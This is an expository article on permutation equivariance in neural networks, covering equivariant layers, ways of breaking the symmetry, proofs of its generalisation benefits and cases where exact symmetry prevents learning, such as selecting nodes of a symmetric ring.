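# Whether to keep or break permutation equivariance in neural networks

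## What is permutation equivariance, and what counts as breaking it?

A function that takes a list of items and returns one output for each is permutation equivariant if reordering the items reorders the outputs in the same way and otherwise leaves them unchanged. A function that returns a single output for the whole list is permutation invariant if that output stays the same whatever the order. Machine-learning researchers build these properties into neural networks (functions with many adjustable numbers, or weights, that training fits to examples) when the data have no inherent order, as with sets of points, molecules and social networks. They also often remove these properties, for instance by attaching to each item a code for its place in the list. Which choice gives better predictions depends on the task and on how prediction quality is judged.

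Subtracting the mean from every entry of a list is permutation equivariant, because reordering the inputs reorders the outputs in the same way. For example, (2, 5, 11) has mean 6 and becomes (−4, −1, 5), while (11, 2, 5) becomes (5, −4, −1). Summing is permutation invariant, because the total is 18 in either order. Computing running totals is neither equivariant nor invariant. It turns (2, 5, 11) into (2, 7, 18) and (11, 2, 5) into (11, 13, 18), which is not a reordering of the first result.

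Let X be a matrix with one row per item, and let P be a permutation matrix, a table of zeros and ones that reorders the rows. Equivariance means f(PX) = P f(X) for every P, and invariance means f(PX) = f(X) for every P. The n! permutations of n items form the symmetric group S_n, which has 3,628,800 members for ten items.

A set has no order, but a computer has to store it in some order. Zaheer, Kottur and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Sets*, give the example of estimating the distances to galaxies in a cluster, where the estimate for each galaxy should not depend on the order in which the catalogue lists its neighbours. Graphs, which are nodes joined by edges, have the same problem. Veličković (2023), in *Everything is Connected*, points out that graphs are usually stored as a matrix X of node features and an adjacency matrix A, with a 1 wherever an edge joins two nodes, and that this requires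 numbering the nodes even though they have no inherent order. Two chemists may number the atoms of a molecule differently and should still predict the same melting point. Renumbering the nodes with a permutation matrix P turns X into PX and A into PAPᵀ, so a function f that makes a prediction for each node should satisfy f(PX, PAPᵀ) = P f(X, A), and a prediction for the whole graph should not change.

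### A layer with two parameters

Equivariance is a severe restriction. Consider a linear map from n numbers to n numbers, which is an n × n matrix W with n² free entries. It is equivariant if WP = PW for every permutation P, or equivalently PWPᵀ = W. Written out entry by entry, this says that W_ij equals the entry in row π(i) and column π(j), for every reordering π. Some reordering carries any item to any other, so all the diagonal entries are equal. Some reordering also carries any pair of distinct items to any other such pair, so all the off-diagonal entries are equal too. Hence

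W = a·I + b·11ᵀ,

where I is the identity matrix and 11ᵀ is the matrix full of ones. Both of these commute with every permutation, so every choice of a and b works. For a hundred items, 10,000 weights have shrunk to two: one multiplies the item itself and the other multiplies the sum of all items.

*Deep Learning with Sets and Point Clouds* (2016) contains this result, and Zaheer and colleagues prove it by swapping two items at a time. Applying the same nonlinear function to every entry preserves equivariance, and so does stacking layers, so a deep network can consist entirely of such layers. If each item carries a vector of features, a and b become matrices whose size depends on the number of features, not the number of items. The layer has two free weights because there is one for each way the indices of W can coincide, and two indices are either equal or different. A linear map from one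 matrix of edge values to another has weights with four indices, which can coincide in 15 ways. In *Invariant and Equivariant Graph Networks*, Maron, Ben-Hamu and colleagues (2018) showed that an equivariant layer of this kind has exactly 15 free parameters, regardless of the number of nodes in the graph.

Three common designs have the symmetry for reasons that are easy to check.

Sum pooling applies one function φ to each item, adds up the results and applies another function ρ to the total. The order of addition doesn't matter, so the output ρ(Σφ(x)) is invariant. Zaheer and colleagues proved that every invariant function has this form when the items come from a countable collection. For real-valued items, their proof covers sets of a fixed size. For example, the product of two numbers can be computed from their sum and the sum of their squares, since xy = ((x + y)² − (x² + y²))/2.

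In a message-passing network, each node repeatedly updates its state from its own features and a summary of its neighbours' features. Renumbering the nodes doesn't change which ones are neighbours. If the summary is a sum, mean or maximum, as *Unifying Graph Neural Networks Through a Common Layer Equation* (2026) requires, each node therefore has the same state as before under its new number.

Self-attention is the central operation of transformers, the networks behind current language models. It computes a query, a key and a value vector for each item. The match between one item's query and another's key sets how much of the second item's value goes into the first item's output. *Attention Mechanisms in Neural Networks* (2026) proves line by line that this operation is permutation equivariant. Reordering the input by a permutation matrix P turns the queries, keys and values Q, K and V into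 PQ, PK and PV. The table of scores QKᵀ becomes PQKᵀPᵀ, and normalising each row preserves that form, so the attention weights S become PSPᵀ. Since PᵀP = I, the output is PSPᵀPV = PSV, which is the old output reordered. *Set Transformer* (2018) deliberately uses this property to process sets by dropping the positional encodings.

All of this concerns the order of the data, not the interchangeability of hidden units inside a network. *Permutation Equivariance of Transformers and Its Applications* (Xu, Xiang and colleagues, 2023) shows that shuffling a transformer's internal features preserves the computation only if you also shuffle the weights to match.

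### Partial symmetry and the stabiliser argument

A network can be equivariant to a subgroup of S_n rather than to all of it. A subgroup is a smaller set of permutations that contains the inverse of each member and the result of performing any two in turn. For example, if the items are split into two fixed clusters, the permutations that keep each item in its own cluster form a subgroup. The stabiliser of an object is the subgroup of permutations that leave it unchanged. A graph's stabiliser is called its automorphism group.

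Stabilisers give an exact account of what happens when one feeds extra information to an equivariant network. Suppose h takes the data X and an extra input v, and is equivariant when both move together: h(PX, Pv) = P h(X, v). Now hold v fixed and define f(X) = h(X, v). For any P with Pv = v,

f(PX) = h(PX, v)
= h(PX, Pv)
= P h(X, v) = P f(X).

So f is equivariant to the stabiliser of v. *Any-Subgroup Equivariant Networks via Symmetry Breaking* (Goel, Lim and colleagues, 2026) builds a family of networks on this argument. The argument guarantees only a minimum of symmetry, since a network with zero weight on v stays fully equivariant. The paper shows that f has no symmetry beyond the stabiliser if different values of v always lead to different outputs.

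With four items, the choice of v works out as follows.

| Extra input v | Permutations that leave it unchanged | Number, out of 24 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The same code for every item: (0, 0, 0, 0) | All | 24 |
| One code per cluster: (1, 1, 2, 2) | Shuffles within each pair | 4 |
| A different code for every item: (1, 2, 3, 4) | Only the one that moves nothing | 1 |
| The edges of a path 1–2–3–4 | Leaving the path alone, or reversing it | 2 |

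Codes on single items can only produce symmetries of the cluster kind. Keeping only the reversal symmetry requires information about pairs of items, such as the edges of the path, so Goel and colleagues put most of their symmetry-breaking inputs on pairs. The usual positional encoding of a transformer, a vector of sines and cosines that differs at every position, belongs in the third row and removes all the symmetry. *Set-LLM* (2025), a language model for prompts that contain a set, such as a list of answer options, keeps some of it. Its position codes restart at the same number for each member of the set. With a suitable attention mask, this makes the model equivariant to reorderings of the members that keep the words inside each one in order.

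Removing all the symmetry also removes the restriction on which continuous functions the network can approximate. *Positional Encoding is All You Need for Scalable Equivariance Constraint Relaxation* (Michaeli, Maron and Soudry, 2026) notes that if h can approximate every continuous equivariant function of X and v, and only the identity leaves v unchanged, then f can approximate every continuous function of X.

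The equivariance error measures how far a function departs from the symmetry. It is the size of the difference between f(PX) and P f(X), usually the maximum over inputs and permutations. *Approximately Equivariant Networks for Imperfectly Symmetric Dynamics* (2022), which studies physical systems rather than permutations, calls a function ε-approximately equivariant when this error is below ε. If the true function has equivariance error E, an exactly equivariant model must be wrong by at least E/2 on some input. The model's outputs for X and PX differ only by the permutation P, so its errors on those two inputs must together account for the whole mismatch in the true function. *Approximation-Generalization Trade-offs under (Approximate) Group Equivariance* (2023) instead uses a definition based on the training loss, because comparing outputs alone gives only partial information about how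 the symmetry affects a model's performance.

The equivariance error from a symmetry-breaking input has a simple upper bound. If the code v is scaled by λ, then f(PX) = h(PX, λv), while P f(X) = h(PX, λPv). The inputs to h differ only in the code, by at most 2λ‖v‖. If each of L layers stretches distances by a factor of at most M, the outputs differ by at most 2λMᴸ‖v‖, which is the bound Michaeli and colleagues prove. Mᴸ can be very large in a deep network, so a small λ does not by itself guarantee a small error, but setting λ to zero always restores equivariance.

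### Relabelling a skeleton and swapping its arms

"The order is arbitrary" can mean two different things, and much confusion about breaking symmetry comes from failing to distinguish them. *Towards fully covariant machine learning* (Villar, Hogg and colleagues, 2023) borrows the distinction between passive and active symmetries from physics. A passive symmetry comes from a free choice in how one writes the data down, and it holds by definition. An active symmetry is a regularity of the world that an experiment could refute.

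Huang, Levie and Villar (2023), in *Approximately Equivariant Graph Networks*, illustrate this with the human skeleton, a graph whose nodes are joints and whose edges are bones. Renumbering the joints in both the measurements and the list of bones changes nothing about the person. A network that receives both should therefore return the same answer under the new numbers, and we can know this without data. Swapping the measurements of the left and right arms, while keeping the numbering and the bones fixed, describes a different person, who is left-handed if the first was right-handed. Requiring f(PX) = P f(X) for this swap assumes that the correct prediction for the second person is the mirror image of the correct prediction for the first. That may be close to true for estimating a pose but quite false for guessing which hand will catch a ball.

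The stabiliser argument connects the two readings. A message-passing network that takes the bones as input is equivariant to every renumbering of the joints. If the bones are held fixed, it is still equivariant to the automorphisms of the skeleton, which include the exchange of left and right. An engineer who adopts such a network for the passive reason therefore also makes an active claim, perhaps without noticing, that the left and right arms are interchangeable. Using a network that receives only the measurements and is equivariant to all of S_n implies the much stronger and less plausible claim that even a wrist and a hip are interchangeable.

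An apparent failure of a passive symmetry can also mean that an input is missing. Villar and colleagues tested this for rotations, using a double pendulum on springs. Its motion does not look the same under every rotation, because gravity points down. They gave a rotation-equivariant network an extra vector to fit along with its weights, and the fitted vector ended up 0.00016 radians from the true direction of gravity. When that vector is held fixed, the remaining symmetries are the rotations and reflections that leave it unchanged. A positional encoding can supply the missing input for permutations if an item's position affects the answer.

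### Ways of breaking it, and what to measure

The methods in use differ in where they put the asymmetry:

- A positional encoding adds to each item's features, or places beside them, a vector that depends on where the item stands.
- A node identifier gives each node of a graph its own label, often a random one, so that nodes with identical surroundings can receive different outputs.
- An attention mask makes the flow between two items depend on their positions. The causal mask of language models, which blocks each word from drawing on later ones, is an example, and *Transformer Dissection* (2019) proves that attention with it is not equivariant.
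- A network for a smaller group ties together only those weights that the chosen subgroup exchanges.
- A learned correction adds an unconstrained branch to an equivariant layer, with a coefficient that sets its strength.
- A penalty on the equivariance error turns the symmetry from a rule into a preference.
- Constraint relaxation breaks the symmetry during training and restores it exactly before anyone uses the network.

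One can make any function equivariant by averaging its suitably reordered outputs over the whole group. However, *Universal Invariant and Equivariant Graph Neural Networks* (2019) treats this construction as trivial, and for S_n the average has n! terms.

A report that one of these methods "helps" may refer to any of three outcomes, and a method can improve one without improving the others. One is error on new data that resemble the training data. *Spatial Priors via Space Filling Curves* (Candogan, Afzal and colleagues, 2026) tests this with vision transformers, which cut an image into patches and, without position information, treat the patches as an unordered set. The method multiplies the attention score between patches i and j by γ^|i − j|, with γ at most 1, averaging over several routes through the image. With 1,000 training examples per task, accuracy rose by up to 8.7% on individual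 tasks. This is good evidence about accuracy on ordinary images but not on images with shuffled patches, which there is little reason to test for photographs.

For tables, people have reason to ask how much reordering the input changes a model's predictions. *EquiTabPFN* (2025) retrained TabPFN, a transformer that classifies the rows of small tables, and counted how often its predictions changed when the class labels came in a different order. The predictions were clearly inconsistent across more than 500 random datasets, and the inconsistency shrank only slowly during training. An equivariant design has no such inconsistency by construction, but its predictions can still be wrong. For example, a network that returns zero for every item is perfectly equivariant.

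The remaining outcome is ease of training, meaning whether the optimiser finds good weights. Michaeli and colleagues cite earlier findings that strictly equivariant networks can stall during training at points that unconstrained networks escape, even when the best solution is equivariant. Their method breaks the symmetry during training but deploys a strictly equivariant network. They tested it mainly on rotations and translations. They warn that a network that stays asymmetric in use can rely on quirks of its dataset and become more vulnerable when the data change. Better scores from such a method are evidence about optimisation, not about whether the finished network should depend on order.

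## How much does exact equivariance provably improve generalisation?

A model generalises well if its error is low on new data from the same source as its training data. A network with built-in permutation equivariance does not have to use training examples to learn that order is irrelevant, so people expect it to generalise better. *Provably Strict Generalisation Benefit for Equivariant Models* (Elesedy and Zaidi, 2021) gave the first proof that the improvement is strictly greater than zero. The proof applies to linear models. It is short, and it is clear where it uses each assumption.

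In what follows, N is the number of items and n is the number of training examples, so the full permutation group is S_N.

### Splitting a predictor into two parts

Take any predictor f that returns one number per item. Group averaging makes it equivariant: reorder the input, apply f, undo the reordering on the output, and average the results over all N! permutations:

(Qf)(X) = (1/N!) Σ_P P⁻¹ f(PX).

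If f is already equivariant, every term in the sum equals f(X), so averaging changes nothing. Otherwise there is a remainder, f⊥ = f − Qf, which averages to zero. For example, suppose f(x₁, x₂) = (x₁, 0). Swapping the inputs, applying f and swapping the outputs back gives (0, x₂), so the average is (x₁/2, x₂/2) and the remainder is (x₁/2, −x₂/2).

The remainder is orthogonal to every equivariant function, in the sense that the expected dot product of their outputs is zero. To see why, let s be equivariant and let a be a remainder. Suppose also that the input distribution is invariant, which means that X and PX are equally likely for every P. Then

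E[s(X)·a(X)] = E[s(PX)·a(PX)]
= E[P s(X)·a(PX)]
= E[s(X)·P⁻¹a(PX)].

The first step uses the invariance of the distribution, the second uses the equivariance of s, and the third holds because reordering two vectors in the same way preserves their dot product. The left side does not depend on P, so it equals the average of the right side over all P, which is E[s(X)·(Qa)(X)] = 0.

Now suppose the data are Y = f*(X) + noise, where the target f* is equivariant and the noise has mean zero and is independent of X. The error of f is f* − f = (f* − Qf) − f⊥. The bracket is equivariant and therefore orthogonal to f⊥, so Pythagoras' theorem gives

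E‖Y − f(X)‖² − E‖Y − Qf(X)‖² = E‖f⊥(X)‖².

Deleting the remainder lowers the expected squared error by exactly the remainder's mean squared size. This holds for any predictor with finite mean squared output, including a neural network, however it was trained.

The guarantee requires the target f* to be equivariant. If f* has a non-equivariant remainder, the cross term no longer vanishes, and averaging adds a bias that can outweigh the error it removes.

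The guarantee also requires an invariant input distribution, a condition that is easier to overlook. Suppose a predictor for two items is right about the second item and wrong by x₁ about the first. Averaging the predictor over both orders changes its error from (x₁, 0) to (x₁/2, x₂/2). If x₁² is 1 on average and x₂² is 9, the mean squared error rises from 1 to 2.5, even though the target is symmetric. This limits the guarantee but is not a reason to avoid equivariance, because an equivariant network trained directly on such data could still represent the target. When the order is only an artefact of storage, as in a catalogue that lists galaxies by brightness, shuffling each list before training and testing makes the distribution invariant.

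Finally, the improvement depends on the original predictor f. If f has already learned the symmetry, f⊥ is zero and enforcing equivariance brings no improvement. Proving a strict benefit therefore requires showing that ordinary training leaves f⊥ nonzero.

### The saving in linear regression

Elesedy and Zaidi show this for least squares. Each item has one feature, the features are independent standard Gaussian numbers, and the target is an equivariant linear map. Each of the N outputs carries independent noise with variance σ². One fits an unrestricted N × N matrix W to n examples and then averages it over the group. For n above N + 1, the expected saving is

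σ² (N² − D) / (n − N − 1),

where D is the dimension of the space of equivariant linear maps. W has N² free entries and the symmetry leaves D of them free, so N² − D is the number of directions in which W can only be wrong. Noise in the training data pushes W in each of these directions, at an expected cost of σ²/(n − N − 1) per direction.

For the full permutation group, D is 2, because an equivariant linear layer has only the two weights a and b. With ten items, N² − D is 98, so the saving is 98/39 ≈ 2.51 noise variances with 50 examples and 98/489 ≈ 0.20 with 500. The same calculation gives the whole estimation error, the error from having finitely many examples. All figures below are sums over the ten outputs, in units of σ².

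| Training examples | Unavoidable noise | Estimation error, plain fit | Estimation error after averaging | Saving |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 12 | 10 | 100 | 2 | 98 |
| 50 | 10 | 2.56 | 0.05 | 2.51 |
| 500 | 10 | 0.204 | 0.004 | 0.200 |

Averaging removes 98% of the estimation error in every row, but it reduces total error by a fifth with 50 examples and by only 2% with 500. Fitting a and b directly, which is closer to what people do in practice, works slightly better than averaging, with an estimation error of about 0.04 at 50 examples.

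I would not read much into the first row, because plain least squares is unstable when the number of examples barely exceeds the number of inputs. The expected saving is infinite for n between N − 1 and N + 1. In practice people would add a penalty on large weights, and the formula does not cover that comparison. With fewer than N − 1 examples, averaging can help even without noise, because the data leave part of the target undetermined.

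In a linear model, the saving depends on how many weights the symmetry eliminates, and the size of the group matters little here. The cyclic shifts of ten items form a group with 10 members, against 3,628,800 for the full permutation group. They reduce the 100 weights to ten free ones, so the saving at 50 examples is 90/39, or about 2.31, which is 92% of the saving from the full group. If the target is a single invariant number, permutation symmetry reduces ten weights to one and the saving is 9/39, or about 0.23.

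The plain fit in this comparison uses each example in only one order. Least squares fitted to all N! reorderings of every example would already be equivariant, so averaging would not improve it.

### Why a smaller upper bound does not prove a benefit

Most earlier theory doesn't prove that equivariance reduces test error, because it compares only upper bounds. It concludes that equivariance helps because the upper bound is smaller for an equivariant model than for an unrestricted one, but the errors themselves could still be equal. For example, if one model's error is at most 0.3 and the other's is at most 0.5, both errors could be 0.1.

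Elesedy and Zaidi object to arguments from the VC dimension, the largest number of points that a class of models can label in every possible way, because a lower VC dimension implies only that the smaller class does better on some distribution of data, which may not resemble real data. On common distributions, ordinary training might find a nearly symmetric solution by itself. They also derive a bound of this type, showing that a network of L permutation-equivariant layers of width N has a VC dimension at most of order L² log(LN log(LN)), which grows only logarithmically with the width. This is a large reduction in capacity, but it is compatible with no difference in test error.

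A lower bound on the saving avoids the problem, and Elesedy (2021), in *Provably Strict Generalisation Benefit for Invariance in Kernel Methods*, proves one for a nonlinear method. Kernel ridge regression predicts with a weighted sum of similarities to the training examples. A fixed function k(x, x′), the kernel, measures similarity, and a penalty of strength ρ discourages complicated solutions. Theorists often study it because very wide neural networks behave like kernel methods in some regimes. For an invariant target and an invariant input distribution, the expected saving from averaging is at least

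σ² d_eff / (√n M + ρ/√n)²,

where M is the largest value of k(x, x). The full bound has a further term, never negative, that depends on the target. The effective dimension d_eff measures the part of the kernel that averaging removes. One subtracts from k(x, x′) its average over all reorderings of x′, squares what is left, and takes the mean over pairs of inputs.

The effective dimension is zero only if the method is already invariant. Otherwise, plain kernel ridge regression does not fully learn the symmetry from a finite number of noisy examples. This resolves the worry about the comparison model, at least for this method.

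The guaranteed saving can be tiny. For inputs of ten numbers scaled to unit length, with the dot product as kernel, ρ = 1 and 50 examples, d_eff is 9/100 and the noise term guarantees a saving of 0.0017 σ². The exact formula for unpenalised regression with Gaussian inputs gave 0.23 σ² for a comparable problem. The theorem is therefore good evidence that the benefit exists, but its bound is a poor guide to the size. Elesedy expects that the constant in the bound can be improved.

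### What a factor of N! means

Much larger numbers appear when the target can be any smooth function. Tahmasebi and Jegelka (2023), in *The Exact Sample Complexity Gain from Invariances for Kernel Regression*, show that the error of kernel ridge regression with an invariant kernel scales as

(σ² V / n)^(s/(s + d/2)),

where d is the dimension of the input space, s measures how smooth the target is, and V is the volume of the input space once all reorderings of an input count as a single point. They also prove that no method can do better in the worst case, apart from a constant factor.

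Permutation symmetry reduces V by a factor of N!. Any list of N numbers between 0 and 1 can be sorted, and the sorted lists fill only 1/N! of the cube of all lists, so a learner that uses the symmetry has to cover only that region. Dividing V by N! has the same effect as multiplying n by N!, for graphs with N nodes as well as for sets. By this reckoning, a method that ignores the symmetry would need about 363 million labelled sets of ten items to match a method that uses it and has a hundred.

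That figure needs two corrections.

Exact invariance to permutations of N items has the effect of multiplying the number of examples, n, by N!. For fixed N, this reduces the error by a constant factor but does not change the exponent that sets how fast error falls as n grows. In *On the Sample Complexity of Learning under Invariance and Geometric Stability*, Bietti, Venturi and Bruna (2021) work out the rate for targets assumed only to be Lipschitz, meaning the output changes by at most a fixed multiple of the change in the input. When the input is ten numbers on a sphere, the squared error falls as n^(−2/11), so multiplying n by 10! lowers the error by a factor of about 16. Halving the error again takes about 45 times as many examples, with or without the symmetry. Continuous symmetries can also improve the exponent. Tahmasebi and Jegelka find that they do so for a cloud of N points in three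 dimensions, where rotations and translations reduce the dimension d from 3N to 3N − 6.

The other correction is that the full factor appears only in the limit of very many examples. Bietti and colleagues measure the gain by the fraction of independent polynomials of a given degree on the sphere that are invariant. This fraction approaches 1/N! as the degree grows, but it starts much higher. For ten numbers, it is 1 in 10 at degree one, 1 in 54 at degree two and 1 in 105 at degree three. A small dataset can determine only low-degree polynomials, so it gives a gain of tens or hundreds rather than 3.6 million. The degree-one figure matches the earlier linear result, where the symmetry reduced ten weights to one.

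The gain from the full permutation group approaches its limit slowly because the group contains swaps of just two items, which leave most of the input in place. For large N, Bietti and colleagues also prove a smaller gain, of order (N/2 + 1)!/2, that can appear with far fewer examples. With 24 items, this is about 3 billion, compared with 6 × 10²³ for the full factor. They add that an earlier analysis by Mei, Misiakiewicz and Montanari, in which the dimension grows with the number of examples, may give only polynomial gains even for groups of exponential size.

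Their experiment is small but fits the theory. They generated 5,000 training examples from a permutation-invariant function of six numbers and compared kernels with different built-in symmetries. The kernel invariant to all 720 permutations needed the fewest examples, ahead of kernels invariant only to cyclic shifts of the whole list or of blocks within it. This supports the ranking of the groups but is weaker evidence for the size of the factor. The data were also synthetic, and the target function was exactly symmetric by design.

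### Bounds for deep networks

The sorting argument also works outside kernel methods. *Group Symmetry in PAC Learning* (Elesedy, 2022) shows that learning with invariant or equivariant models reduces to learning on a space with one representative of each set of equivalent inputs. PAC ("probably approximately correct") learning is a framework for proving that a learner will have low error with high probability.

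Sannai, Imaizumi and Kawano (2019), in *Improved Generalization Bounds of Group Invariant / Equivariant Deep Networks*, apply the idea to deep networks. They count how many small balls it takes to cover the space of sorted inputs, and the count has N! in its denominator. With probability at least 1 − 2ε, the gap between training and test loss of an invariant network is then at most

√(C / (N! n^(2/N))) + √(2 ln(1/(2ε)) / n),

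for some constant C. For equivariant networks, (N − 1)! replaces N!. Each output of an equivariant network belongs to one particular item, and only the other N − 1 items are interchangeable from its point of view.

The first term can be extremely small. For ModelNet40, a collection of three-dimensional shapes, with 100 points per shape and 9,843 training shapes, the paper gives a value of about 10⁻¹⁵⁶. I calculate 10⁻⁷⁹ when C is left out, but the discrepancy hardly matters because the second term, which does not depend on the group, is 0.025 at 95% confidence. The paper's figure for an ordinary bound without symmetry is about 0.01, counting only its order in n. The factorial improvement therefore makes the first term negligible, but the total bound remains at the level set by the number of examples.

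The first term also falls very slowly with more data. It scales as n^(−1/N), so for inputs of 100 points, halving it would take 2¹⁰⁰ times as many examples. Sannai and colleagues describe this slow rate as the trade-off for the factorial gain.

One experiment tested the bound on a Deep Sets network with 60 training examples. The task was to add up 48 numbers, grouped into 2, 4, 6 or 8 items. As the number of items grew, and with it the amount of symmetry, the gap between training and test loss shrank at about the rate the bound predicts. The experiment did not include an unrestricted network, so it did not measure the advantage over having no symmetry.

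PAC-Bayesian bounds take the trained weights into account. They bound the error of a random network, drawn from a distribution around the trained one, by its training error plus a penalty for how far that distribution is from one fixed before training. *A PAC-Bayesian Generalization Bound for Equivariant Networks* (Behboodi, Cesa and Cohen, 2022) derives such a bound for equivariant networks and converts it into a bound on the trained network itself. In the paper's experiments, which use rotations and reflections rather than permutations, the bound followed the measured generalisation error as the group grew larger and the number of training examples stayed fixed.

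In those experiments, enlarging the symmetry group soon stopped helping when the data contained only low frequencies, but continued to help when the data contained high frequencies. This resembles the polynomial argument, where a larger group also helps only if the problem has enough fine detail for the extra symmetry to rule something out.

Behboodi and colleagues acknowledge that their bound does not fall as the training set grows, although the true error does. The bound may therefore be useful for comparing architectures on one dataset, but not for estimating how many training examples a symmetry replaces. It also has the weakness of upper bounds already described.

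### Computing with the symmetry

These gains reduce the number of examples needed, but a method that needs few examples may still need a lot of computation. The invariant kernel of Bietti and colleagues averages an ordinary kernel over all permutations, so directly computing the similarity between two inputs of ten items each takes about 3.6 million evaluations of the ordinary kernel.

*Achieving Approximate Symmetry Is Exponentially Easier than Exact Symmetry* (2025) counts how many times a procedure must apply a group element to make an arbitrary function symmetric. Exact symmetry can require a number proportional to the size of the group, while approximate symmetry requires only a number proportional to the logarithm of that size. For permutations of ten items, these numbers are 3,628,800 and about 15, before constant factors. The result applies to finite groups and symmetry imposed by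 averaging. Sum pooling and the two-weight layer are exactly symmetric by construction, so they don't need averaging.

Finding the right function can also be hard, even when the symmetry is true and known. *On Quantum Learning Advantage Under Symmetries* (2026) quotes a lower bound for algorithms that learn from approximate averages over the data instead of individual examples. For functions of N bits with a known symmetry, the number of averages they need grows in inverse proportion to the probability that two random inputs are equivalent under the symmetry.

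Under the full permutation group, two bit strings are equivalent if they contain the same number of ones. Two random 50-bit strings are equivalent with probability about 0.08, so the bound is no real obstacle. Under cyclic shifts the probability is about 4 × 10⁻¹⁴, and the bound becomes enormous unless the averages are extremely precise. Cyclic symmetry reduces the number of distinct inputs by a factor of nearly 50, but more than 20 trillion remain.

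## What can too much symmetry make impossible or costly to learn?

The savings in the last section assume that the target function is equivariant. A task can look symmetric, because its nodes are numbered arbitrarily, and still violate this assumption. For example, no permutation-equivariant network can select two opposite nodes in a ring of four, 1–2–3–4–1, when all four have the same features.

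Even when the target is equivariant, an equivariant network may need more neurons than an unconstrained one to represent it. Removing the symmetry from the architecture may not be enough, because a network with no built-in symmetry can still learn slowly if its training procedure treats all input coordinates alike.

### Outputs inherit the symmetry of the input

Suppose a permutation P leaves the input x unchanged, so Px = x. If f is equivariant, then

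f(x) = f(Px) = P f(x),

so P leaves the output unchanged too. Kaba and Ravanbakhsh (2023), in *Symmetry Breaking and Equivariant Neural Networks*, call this Curie's principle, after the physicist Pierre Curie, who wrote in 1894 that the symmetries of causes reappear in their effects.

Consider a ring of four nodes with identical features. Rotating it by one step moves each node to the next but leaves the features and edges unchanged, so the rotation is an automorphism. An equivariant network must therefore give each node the same output as the next, which makes all four outputs equal. The network can select all four nodes or none. More layers, data or training can't change this, because the proof assumes only that the network is equivariant.

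An equivariant network gives the same output to all nodes in an orbit, which is a set of nodes that automorphisms map to one another. Message-passing networks also fail to tell some different graphs apart, but this is a separate problem that a more powerful equivariant network can avoid.

Exact symmetry can be common enough in data to matter. Kaba and Ravanbakhsh prove that a list of real numbers drawn from a continuous distribution has no symmetry, with probability one, but they also give reasons not to rely on this. Graphs are discrete, real data often favour symmetric cases, and the ReLU activation function, which replaces negative numbers with zero, can create ties inside the network. Lawrence, Portilheiro and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Equivariant Networks with Probabilistic Symmetry Breaking*, found that at least 44% of the graphs in one random-graph benchmark had an automorphism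 besides the identity.

Inputs that are almost symmetric cause trouble too. If f is equivariant and stretches distances by a factor of at most k, then

‖P f(x) − f(x)‖ = ‖f(Px) − f(x)‖ ≤ k‖Px − x‖.

Suppose nodes 1 and 3 of the ring carry a small feature ε and the others carry zero. Turning the ring by one step changes the features by 2ε, but it changes the desired output (1, 0, 1, 0) by 2. The network therefore needs k of at least 1/ε, so it must amplify a feature of size 0.01 a hundredfold. A network that sensitive will also amplify measurement noise.

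### Allowing a choice between equivalent answers

The ring has two correct answers, nodes 1 and 3 or nodes 2 and 4, and no reason to prefer either. One way out is to demand equivariance only up to the symmetries of the input. Kaba and Ravanbakhsh define relaxed equivariance by the condition

f(Px) = P S f(x) for some S in the stabiliser of x.

S can depend on P and x. If the network selects nodes 1 and 3 under one numbering, then after renumbering it must select either the same two nodes or the other two, and both pairs are opposite. If x has no symmetry, S can only be the identity, so the condition is ordinary equivariance.

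Xie and Smidt (2024), in *Equivariant Symmetry Breaking Sets*, also arrive at relaxed equivariance, but they start with a function that returns the whole set of valid answers. They require that set to be equivariant, and picking one member of it then gives a function with the relaxed property.

Kaba and Ravanbakhsh also derive a condition on a linear layer's weights that gives the layer relaxed equivariance. They warn that the condition could take a lot of computation to solve for large groups, and the symmetric group is very large. Their paper has no experiments.

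*Orbit-Equivariant Graph Neural Networks* (Morris, Cuenca Grau and Horrocks, 2024) proposes orbit-equivariance, a weaker property than equivariance. Renumbering the graph may change which node in an orbit (a set of interchangeable nodes) gets which output, but not the collection of outputs in that orbit, counting repeats. The motivating example is fluroxene, an anaesthetic with three interchangeable fluorine atoms. Replacing one of them with chlorine and another with bromine raises the molecule's lipophilicity, its tendency to dissolve in fats, from 1.7 to 2.4 on a logarithmic scale. An equivariant network has to treat all three atoms alike, so it cannot output this change.

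Orbit-equivariance is enough for fluroxene because all three fluorines sit on the same carbon, so every permutation of them is an automorphism. It is not enough for the four-node ring, where all the nodes form one orbit, because it fixes how many nodes the network selects but not how they are arranged. A function that selects opposite nodes under one numbering and adjacent nodes under another is still orbit-equivariant, but relaxed equivariance rules it out.

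The two architectures that Morris and colleagues introduce have this weakness. Each runs an ordinary graph network, finds the orbits, and then assigns different outputs to nodes in the same orbit without any further exchange between them. If the assignment follows the node numbering, it might always select the first and third nodes of the orbit. In a ring of four nodes, those two are opposite each other in only one of the three distinct ways to number the ring. The procedure for finding orbits can also merge two different orbits, in which case the guarantee no longer holds.

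They compare these designs with two older ones, which use fixed or random node identifiers. Fixed identifiers let a network approximate any function on graphs of a given size, but they guarantee no symmetry. Random identifiers make the network equivariant on average over the random draws, though a single run may not even be orbit-equivariant.

### Making the distribution equivariant

A network that chooses at random can be equivariant in a different sense, through its distribution of outputs. Suppose it selects nodes 1 and 3 half the time and nodes 2 and 4 the other half. Turning the ring by one node swaps the two answers but leaves the probabilities unchanged. The distribution therefore has the ring's symmetry, as Curie's principle requires, but neither output does. Lawrence and colleagues use this idea in a method called SymPE, which can be applied to permutations.

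1. An equivariant network gives each node a score.
2. The method sorts the nodes by score and breaks ties at random.
3. It hands out a learned list of codes in that order.
4. A second equivariant network receives the codes along with the original features.

The codes are a symmetry-breaking input, but unlike a fixed positional encoding, they are reordered with the nodes, because renumbering the nodes also renumbers the scores that determine the codes. The distribution of outputs therefore stays equivariant.

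Lawrence and colleagues prove that this kind of construction can represent every equivariant distribution if the second network is flexible enough and receives an independent random number. They also extend a result by Elesedy and Zaidi, on removing the non-equivariant part of a predictor, to cover randomised predictors and equivariant distributions of targets.

Plain random noise on every node would also give an equivariant distribution, but SymPE is designed to use less randomness. Ideally, it draws uniformly from the orderings that bring the input to a chosen standard form. The ring has eight automorphisms, so eight of the 24 orderings do this. Sorting doesn't achieve this ideal, because all four scores tie and all 24 orderings are equally likely. Finding a standard form for an arbitrary graph is computationally hard, so fast methods use some excess randomness. Lawrence and colleagues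 conjecture that less randomness makes learning easier, since the network has fewer different inputs to map to the same output.

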